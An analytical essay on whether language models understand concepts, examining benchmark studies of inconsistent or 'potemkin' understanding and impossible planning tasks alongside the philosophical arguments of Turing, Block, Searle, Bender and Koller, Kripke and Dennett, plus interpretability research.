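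Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text 1 (a valid use of the concept) or 0 (an invalid one). The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of questions for which f\* is the only interpretation in Fₕ that gives all the right answers. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from f\* elsewhere.

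So a keystone is a valid test for models if models have the same possible interpretations as people. Mancoridis and colleagues also claim that exams designed for people are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do, but this stronger claim doesn't follow. Suppose a model thought that every haiku had to mention a bicycle. Probably no person has ever believed this, but the mistake would show in the model's definition of a haiku. An exam for people fails as a test of models only if a model can pass it despite a misunderstanding that people don't have, and we need an experiment to find out whether that happens.

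The theory also leaves out slips. A person who understands haiku well can still occasionally miscount the syllables. If Fₕ included people like this, no short exam could be a keystone even for people, because they might slip on any poem.

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each one, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then gave the models three tasks that used the concepts: deciding whether something was an example of a concept, writing a new example, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

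The models did much worse on these tasks, even when they had defined the concept correctly. They got about 27% of the yes-or-no judgements wrong, and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then identified the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

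The published figure for the yes-or-no judgements, 55%, is easy to misread because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 100% would mean guessing. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected that this made the numbers look bigger, and halved them to undo the doubling. But the critic also halved the writing and editing scores, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled, and so made the models look better than they were.

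Some of the writing tasks required much more than understanding the concept. For Pareto optimality, a model had to invent a game with nine possible outcomes, of which exactly a specified number were Pareto optimal (no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off). The game needs 18 different payoffs, and checking it means comparing up to 36 pairs of outcomes. For the biases, the model had to illustrate two while avoiding a third. A student who could define all these terms might well fail both tasks, so the 40% partly measures how well models can meet several conditions at once.

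The yes-or-no judgements are a fairer test of the concept itself, though not for every subject. For the biases, Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a particular bias, and the majority verdict counted as the correct answer. When the vote was two to one, a model that agreed with the dissenting psychologist was marked wrong.

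Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that one definition is too little to show that anyone has grasped a concept. When they also required some correct judgements, the models that met this higher standard did only modestly better on further questions. But a model counted as understanding a concept only if it answered ten further questions correctly, and a model that is right 95% of the time on each question will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

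### People who can define but not apply

A critic on LessWrong rejected the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it, and wished that Mancoridis and colleagues had included a human baseline in their study. Students memorise definitions to pass exams, and many could recite the definition of a haiku without being able to write one. The researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought people who understood the concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people make them.

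People make some mistakes of this type. Some of the adults who called 798 an odd number could state the rule for even numbers. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) reports a similar gap for colours. People stated how much of an object had to be a certain colour for them to call it that colour, and then judged pictures. Agreement between their judgements and their stated thresholds dropped to about 30%, probably because people are bad at estimating proportions by eye. When the researchers instead worked out each person's threshold from their judgements, agreement stayed above 80%. A threshold fitted to someone's judgements will match them better than one stated in advance, but the result still suggests that these people followed a consistent rule but described it inaccurately.

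Neither example shows how often people who can define a haiku fail to recognise one. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to define the same 32 concepts, then set them the same tasks on the concepts they defined correctly. Suppose these people got 10% of the yes-or-no judgements wrong. The models' 27% error rate would then be a little less than halfway between the people's rate and the 50% expected from guessing. This would be good evidence that the models understood the concepts less well than those people did, but poor evidence that the models didn't understand them at all.

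### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or no consistent idea. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own text was an example. The two responses conflicted in 11% of cases overall, 32% for GPT-4o, and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. The paper's published scores are double these rates.

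Mancoridis and colleagues concluded that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. Outputs alone can't establish this, because a single idea may be enough to recognise an example but not to produce one. Most people can tell whether a joke is funny, even though few can write a good one to order. GPT-4o applied the concept of rhyme correctly when it classified its own lines as not rhyming.

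The results also suggest that consistency is a poor guide to ability. Of the seven models that did both tests, Qwen2-VL was the worst at writing examples, failing 62% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best, failing 23% of the time. But Qwen2-VL's answers were inconsistent in only about 6% of cases, compared with about 30% for Claude. Qwen2-VL may have written simpler examples, or it may have made the same mistake when writing an example as when judging it.

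In a further test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those, in case it approved of everything. About 31% of the time, the model rejected an answer it had meant to be right or accepted one it had meant to be wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues double this figure to 62% and call the result a lower bound, because a model can also make a mistake and fail to notice it. However, the lower bound on how often something went wrong is the undoubled 31%, provided the questions the models wrote had definite answers.

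One of their examples shows why a contradiction can mislead. Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. The first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. Claude answered that the two were third cousins, but when asked whether this was correct, it said no. The mistake was in the grading, since the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins. A tester who knew nothing about cousins could tell from the contradiction that Claude had made a mistake, but not that its original answer was right.

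The LessWrong critic noticed that reasoning models contradicted themselves less about their own examples but did no better at grading their answers. DeepSeek-R1 did worse at grading than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out its reasoning first. The critic had no explanation for this. A model that is consistent in one of these ways may not be consistent in the other.

### Impossible errands

Models can also know a fact and then make a plan that ignores it. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues published SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 tasks that look like ordinary planning problems but cannot be done. The tasks came in four types:

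- A tool lacks something it needs, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water.
- The surroundings prevent the action, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water.
- The action would have to reverse time or defy biology, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- A substitute only looks like the real thing, such as a photograph of banknotes offered as payment.

Each task also contained numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model avoided the trap if it gave no plan and pointed out that the task was impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 did best out of 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%.

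As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, these percentages don't measure how often models fail to recognize impossible requests in everyday use. They built the test by giving draft tasks to a strong reasoning model and keeping those it failed. If it recognized that a draft was impossible, another model rewrote the draft to make this harder to notice. A model is bound to score low on tasks selected this way, but it might score close to 100% on the impossible requests that people make by accident.

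Models often mentioned the problem and carried on anyway. Wu and colleagues report that one model, GLM-5.1, did so 86% of the time once it had recognised the trap, but their formula leaves out many of the cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap on 27.1% of the tasks, and recognised it but went along on 44.0%. By these figures, the rate at which it went along after recognising the trap was about 62%, which is still high.

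Wu and colleagues then retested four of the models on the tasks where they had recognised the trap but gone along with it. They used three new prompts: a hint to consider whether the task was feasible, a statement of what was wrong with it, and a plain question about the relevant fact without the rest of the story. With the statement or the plain question, each model gave a fully correct response more than 90% of the time. The hint worked as well for GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2, but less well for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues concluded that the original mistakes were a failure of "elicitation, not competence", meaning that the models had the knowledge but the task didn't bring it out.

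The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Wu and colleagues retested only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so it isn't surprising that the models knew about it. They didn't retest the tasks on which a model had never mentioned anything wrong. DeepSeek-R1 may have lacked the relevant knowledge in some of these tasks, which were nearly four times as common for it as tasks on which it noticed the trap and went along.

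Other evidence covers more of the failures. The models avoided fewer traps when a task contained more numbers. The extra numbers shouldn't affect whether a model has learned that water runs through a slotted spoon, but they could easily affect whether it uses that fact. Wu and colleagues also ran all the tasks on two models with a general instruction, such as to check first whether the task was feasible, and both avoided many more traps. This is better evidence than stating what was wrong, because the instruction doesn't reveal the trap. However, every task was impossible, so a model that had only become more likely to reject requests would also have improved. The researchers could have checked for this with possible versions of the same tasks, as Li and colleagues did when they measured selectivity.

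### Having knowledge and using it

A critic might accept all of this evidence and still say that the models don't understand, because understanding requires using knowledge when it is needed. If someone can tell you that a slotted spoon has holes but plans to carry water with it, you would doubt that they understand what holes do.

The argument is about how much help a model may have before its success stops counting as its own. The task tests understanding mainly by requiring the model to notice that the spoon won't work, so a prompt that states this removes most of the test. A correct response to such a prompt shows that the model can accept the fact and infer what follows from it, but not that it can notice the problem by itself.

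The critic's rule is too strict as it stands, though, because people would fail it too. Many people who know that Noah built the Ark fall for the question about Moses. They fail to use what they know, but we still think they understand the story, because they don't make such mistakes often. If someone made the same kind of mistake in half of their everyday plans, we would start to doubt that they understood the things they were planning with, however well they answered questions about them.

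The important figure is how often a system uses a fact it knows, without help, on tasks that nobody selected for difficulty. Suppose a model answers 98% of plain questions about tools correctly. If it also takes the same facts into account in 95% of its plans, it would be natural to call its mistakes lapses. If it does so in only 55%, it would be more accurate to say that it knows the facts but has a weak grasp of their practical importance. SaliTrap can't distinguish between these cases, because its designers selected the tasks for their difficulty.

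In the ability sense of understanding, a system can be able to answer questions about a fact without being able to plan with it, or the reverse. In the inner-model sense, the model may represent the holes in the spoon but fail to connect them with the plan. Wu and colleagues are right that more training on facts about spoons would probably not help much. The critic is also right that what the system knows doesn't help a person relying on its plan if the plan doesn't reflect it.

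*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a milder version of the same split. When researchers asked models to rate nouns on 14 aspects of meaning, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated maximum of 0.89. But when models described abstract concepts freely, they didn't draw on those aspects in the way people do. This is weaker evidence against understanding than a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, because a description can differ from the usual human one without being wrong.

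### Right every time

Humanity's First Exam, the set of easy questions from Kelly and colleagues, measures how consistently models use what they know. Faisal explains that under the exam's main rule, a model gets credit for a family of four related questions only if it answers each of them correctly four times, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The five best models scored about 97% on a single try and an average of 86% under this rule.

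The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than randomly scattered mistakes would produce, so it is weaker evidence of unsteadiness than it may seem. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of the families (0.97^16). GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, which would give it 70% by the same calculation, but it scored 92.4%. Its mistakes must therefore have been concentrated in a few families that it repeatedly got wrong.

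This pattern fits a system with gaps in particular places better than one that gets everything slightly wrong. The gaps were also partial, since the five best models could all solve every family within four attempts. That is a generous standard, because a system guessing between two answers will be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. Even so, these models seem to have had some ability on the questions they had trouble with.

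The exam has 316 questions with pictures and 228 with text only, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Visual errors, rather than problems with language, were behind 73% of the wrong answers. They included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model that gets this wrong may understand the question completely but fail to detect the steam.

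The remaining 27% could bear on language, but some of those questions test arithmetic or symbol manipulation. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning improved answers to text and symbolic questions far more than answers to questions about pictures. This suggests that many of the mistakes on text were lapses the models could correct.

The human figures don't provide a baseline for consistency. Four people answered each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of them got it right. Those people averaged 90.8% on one attempt, lower than the best models' score. Nobody reported how many of them would have got 16 in a row right, so comparing the models' 86% with perfect human consistency would be a mistake.

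### Consistent and wrong

Inconsistency is most useful for showing where a partial understanding stops. If a model defines sonnets correctly and recognises faulty ones but writes faulty ones itself, a tester learns much more from that pattern than from a score of two out of three. The tester can conclude that the model knows something about sonnets, and can look for what makes writing one harder.

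Perfect consistency proves much less. The person who thinks that a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will define, write and judge haiku consistently with that belief. A keyword program always gives the same reply to the same words. A larger version of LOOK-UP could store a definition, examples and verdicts copied from one textbook, and they would never conflict.

With a language model, consistency also depends on how the software picks from the model's probabilities. Suppose the right answer to a question has a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one has 0.1. If the software picks at random according to those probabilities, two answers to the question will disagree 18% of the time. If it always picks the most probable answer, they will never disagree, even if the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. Changing how the software picks can therefore make the answers much more consistent without changing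 what the model has learned.

Consistency across different tasks is harder to achieve through a shortcut, but a system can still achieve it with the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that people and models gave for puzzles made of coloured grids. About 5% of the people's rules and 17% of the models' rules were correct but were not the ones the puzzles were meant to teach. For example, a model might give the rule "keep the most common colour" for a puzzle meant to teach "keep the largest object". If the largest object always has the most common colour, the model can state its rule, apply it and check its own work without contradicting itself or getting an answer wrong. A tester can expose the difference only with a new puzzle in which the largest object has a rarer colour, and must know the right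 answer to that puzzle.

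## Whether any set of outputs could be enough

A tester who suspects that a model has learned "keep the most common colour" can always write another puzzle, but some other wrong rule might fit that puzzle too. Philosophers have therefore asked whether a system that responded sensibly to everything anyone could ask would have to understand.

### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

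Turing's best argument for judging by conversation is that examiners already use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". This argument doesn't depend on the low standard of fooling 30% of people for five minutes. He imagined an examiner asking the writer of a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day whether "a spring day" would do as well. The writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the writer answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question changes one detail and builds on the previous answer, so a memorised speech would soon be useless.

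Turing was replying to Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then we can't be sure that other people think either. In practice, he wrote, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing didn't treat losing the imitation game as proof that a machine can't think. A machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason.

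### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any such test and understand nothing. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour. Block imagines programmers writing down every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the interrogator responds, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

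The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. It is a conversational version of LOOK-UP, but with an entry for every question.

Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible answers, such as retrieving them from a list, involve no intelligence. He does not claim that a system must work as we do to think, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians are intelligent just because their minds work differently from ours.

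Nobody could build the machine. Suppose a conversation has only 100 words, which take less than a minute to say, and any of 50,000 words could go in each place. That makes 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible strings, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ strings, or 10²⁰ for every atom. Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's test.

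This objection does not defeat his argument, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to answer sensibly. A definition of gold as anything that looks like gold would be wrong if a different metal could look the same, even if nobody could ever make that metal.

The size of the machine matters much more when we ask what a real system's answers are evidence of. If a real system sustains a long, unplanned conversation, we can be practically certain that it isn't retrieving whole conversations from a complete list. But Block suggests that a smaller store of conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. A language model might rely on a similar mixture, so testers still need new questions.

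The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to answer sensibly without a search that grows explosively as the task gets longer. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He was right, but the concession makes little practical difference, since any machine that could exist and pass a long test would have to meet that condition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, instead attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour. But the machine prints words that an intelligent person might have typed, so this explanation works only if behaviour includes something besides the words.

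### The Chinese room

The best-known argument of this kind concerns programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) set out to refute the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

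Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the writing consists of information about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that he is handing back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Block's argument works only against machines with very simple processing, but Searle meant his to apply to every program, however sophisticated.

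The *systems reply* is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the paper he works on, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a procedure they carry out understands. Suppose someone memorises a chess program written as operations on meaningless numbers and works through it in their head. They might not know that they are playing chess, but the procedure could beat a grandmaster. So a procedure can have an ability that the person carrying it out lacks. Searle could reply that playing chess well isn't the same as understanding chess, and he complains that the systems reply simply insists that the system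 understands. But he also assumes that his is the only understanding in the room that could matter.

The room understands the stories in the ability sense, because Searle stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. It might also understand them in the inner-model sense, because the rules and texts include information about how restaurants work. Searle most clearly lacks understanding in the third sense, the experience of grasping what the Chinese means.

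Our intuitions about the room are also hard to trust. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token. A man who did one every second would take more than 3,000 years to produce one token. The argument doesn't require anyone to do this, but when we picture a man with a rule book, we are picturing something very different from the process we are supposed to judge.

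### Outputs as evidence

Critics asked Searle how he knew that other people understand Chinese, if not from their behaviour. He replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He also agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that a robot had a mind if it behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it.

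Searle and Block deny that giving the right outputs is the same as understanding, but they can still accept that outputs are evidence of it. A fever is not an infection, but it gives a doctor reason to suspect one. Likewise, mistakes can be evidence that a system lacks understanding, even though making them is not the same as lacking it.

Answers that seem to show understanding can stop being evidence of it once we learn how the system produced them. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and plays the second's response against the first. His games look like strong evidence of genius until someone discovers this method, and then they are no longer evidence of it.

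Searle thinks we likewise stop treating a robot's behavior as evidence of understanding once we learn that it is running a program. But we discount Jones's moves because we know that copying moves takes no skill at chess. To discount a program's answers in the same way, we would already have to know that no program can understand, which the Chinese room argument was supposed to show. Anyone who doubts that argument can still treat good answers as evidence.

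### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn this relation. Their claim can be tested using a system's outputs.

In their example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how speaker B will reply to speaker A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It gets by in small talk. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some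 sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are and has nothing useful to suggest.

Searle imagined a system that answers perfectly without understanding, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system without access to meaning will sooner or later answer badly. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only to predict text.

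That prediction was wrong. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that even small Transformers have since learned to add. He compares the octopus to an astronomer, who also has to infer hidden causes from patterns. An octopus that feels the tides might notice that certain words appear in the messages when the water is high, and then use those words to work out others. It would have to prefer simple explanations, because countless complicated ones would also fit the messages. Unlike many scientists, it couldn't run experiments on the islands.

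The failed prediction doesn't refute the argument from the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that reference, the link between a word and a thing, determines meaning. We understand "aphid-sized accordion", though there is no such thing. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online. It is a stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery, and text contains a great deal of information about those connections.

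They accept that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut. It might not need much help, though. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that representations of words learned from text map precisely onto representations learned from images. If so, the octopus may already have learned how coconuts, ropes and sticks relate to one another, and seeing a few labelled objects might let it identify many more. This still partly supports Bender and Koller, because somebody would have to show it those objects.

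Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, also partly support them. They ask how well any listener could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The listener's uncertainty about M after hearing U is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains when the listener knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes. Suppose a builder shouts "Slab!", which could mean any of four equally likely things, and anyone on the site can tell which. Without the context, the uncertainty is two bits, the information needed to pick one of four options, and the context removes all of it. A listener who has only the word will be right at best 25% of the time, however much text it has studied.

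A person who received the word "Slab!" by telegraph couldn't tell what the speaker meant either. The limit concerns what a speaker meant on one occasion, so a system could reach it and still know what a slab is. When a system misses a speaker's meaning because the words didn't determine it, the mistake is very weak evidence against understanding. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a chatbot usually has that. They add that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, since human ratings of answers carry information about whether communication succeeded. The octopus is therefore an imperfect stand-in for a modern chatbot.

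Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, although he knows nothing true about him beyond trivialities. His word refers to Peano because of how other people have used it. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. A language model learns from sentences that people used to talk about Peano, so its words may refer to him too if the model counts as part of our linguistic community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

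Even if they are right, a model's words could refer to Peano without the model understanding much about him, as in Luke's case. The ants' sentence isn't a mistake, because it doesn't mean anything, so a critic who calls a language model's sentence false must suppose that something gave it a meaning.

### When an output counts as a mistake

One of the sample questions in Turing's paper is to add 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds the answer comes back as 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would deliberately get some sums wrong, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The wrong answer may therefore be a good imitation of a person.

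Turing also distinguished breakdowns in a machine from what he called "errors of conclusion", such as printing a false equation. A machine can make errors of conclusion only if its outputs mean something.

The philosopher Saul Kripke made the problem sharper in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. We assume that they have been using "plus" to mean addition. But their past answers fit another rule, "quus", equally well:

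x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Now suppose we ask them for 68 + 57 and they answer 5. We could say that they were adding and made a mistake, or that they were following quus and got it right. The two descriptions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the person understands addition. When we call the answer a mistake, we have already assumed that their rule was addition.

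More questions would help. If the person also answers 5 to 70 + 80 and 91 + 60, they are probably following quus, and if they get those right, the 5 was probably a slip. But any finite set of correct answers also fits some rule that differs from addition only for numbers larger than those tested. Kripke asked the more radical question of what fact about a person could make it true that they meant addition at all. Testers don't need to answer that question to accept that outputs alone never determine a single rule.

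Someone who asks a chatbot for 68 + 57 in ordinary English wants the sum, so an answer of 5 is wrong whatever rule produced it. Kripke's problem arises when a critic tries to infer why the chatbot gave that answer. A model that answers "two" to the question about Moses and the Ark may have failed to recall the story, or may have succeeded in producing the most likely continuation. Knowing that the system made a mistake, which is the first step of the error-analysis argument, isn't enough to determine which happened.

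Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued that we can identify someone's errors only if they get much else right. If a friend says that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, we conclude that they are wrong about haiku. If they add that a haiku has four wheels and runs on petrol, we start to suspect that they mean something else by the word. Similarly, GPT-3's story about the deadly grape juice looks like a mistake about grape juice partly because the model otherwise wrote about it as something people drink. A system that got everything about grape juice wrong wouldn't have a mistaken idea of it, because nothing would connect its words with grape juice in particular.

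A critic can accept this and still use the error-analysis argument. A model's sentence can be false even if the model has no beliefs, just as a misprint can make a sentence in a textbook false. The critic needs the background Davidson describes only to claim that the system misunderstands something rather than understands nothing. Davidson also wouldn't have accepted good conversation as enough to show understanding, because he thought an interpreter has to know how a speaker's words are connected with things in the world, which typed messages don't show.

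Dennett's general view of belief is more favourable to judging by outputs. He holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a reasonable agent with beliefs and goals, and that there is no deeper fact to discover. On this view, mistakes matter because they make the predictions fail. If a model says, when asked, that water runs through a slotted spoon, but then plans to carry water in one, crediting it with that belief lets us predict its answer but not its plan. We then have reason to credit it with something less than the full belief, and it would be pointless to ask whether it "really" has the belief.

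Dennett's account deals well with partial understanding, but it seems to count too many things as believers. Searle objected to a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. A defender of Dennett can reply that we predict a thermostat just as well by describing its switch, so talk of beliefs adds very little. That reply works less well for Block's machine, because crediting it with Aunt Bertha's beliefs would predict very well what it prints. Dennett's condition about explosive searching excludes the machine, but applying that condition requires information beyond the machine's outputs.

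### Looking inside

Unlike Turing's interrogator, researchers can examine a language model's calculations. What they find sometimes changes what we should infer from a right answer, as it did when Vafa and colleagues found impossible streets in their taxi model.

They can also explain a wrong answer. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes work by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University on questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" A model processes its input in a series of layers, and the group found that models readily identified Stevie Wonder as the singer, but sometimes too late for the remaining layers to find his mother. A tester who saw only the outputs might have concluded that the model didn't know who sang the song.

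A 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, confirmed some interpretations of a model's outputs and overturned others. The researchers traced which internal features (patterns of activity that seem to stand for something) led Claude 3.5 Haiku to its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing that feature with one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". So the model was at least partly identifying the state first, though the researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

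Haiku also correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got this, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. In fact, one group of features inside the model had computed the approximate size of the sum while another had computed that it must end in 5. The explanation would have misled anyone who took it as evidence of how the model adds. But it would be mechanistic chauvinism to conclude that the model can't add because it doesn't use the school method.

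Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model they studied, Haiku, was much weaker than today's leading models.

A more basic objection is that researchers interpret what they find inside a model by looking at what it does. They call a feature "Texas" because it is active when the text is about Texas and changing it changes answers about Texas. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, even define competence this way. They alter a model's internal representation of, say, the relation between a laser and the broader category "device", and measure whether its predictions change as they should. Kripke's problem also applies here, because a feature that seems to stand for addition in every case the researchers checked might do something else with larger numbers.

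Another danger is that the researchers' tools, rather than the model, produce the result. Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, trained a language model on programs that steer a virtual robot. He then trained a second system, called a probe, to read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal numbers. The probe might have learned to work these out from the programs itself. To test this, Jin changed what the commands meant and checked whether the probe could adapt. It couldn't, which suggests that the original information came from the model.

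The objection shows that internal evidence can't replace outputs, but internal evidence can still add to them. Doctors learned to read scans by comparing them with patients' symptoms, and a scan can now reveal a tumour before there are any symptoms. Similarly, researchers who have learned what a feature does in familiar cases can use it to predict mistakes that no tester has seen. The impossible streets, for example, gave good reason to expect trouble with detours.

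None of this would change Searle's mind, because he holds that understanding depends on causal powers like those of the brain, and that running the right program is not enough to give a system those powers. He would see even a complete account of a language model's calculations as only a more detailed description of the rules in his Chinese room.
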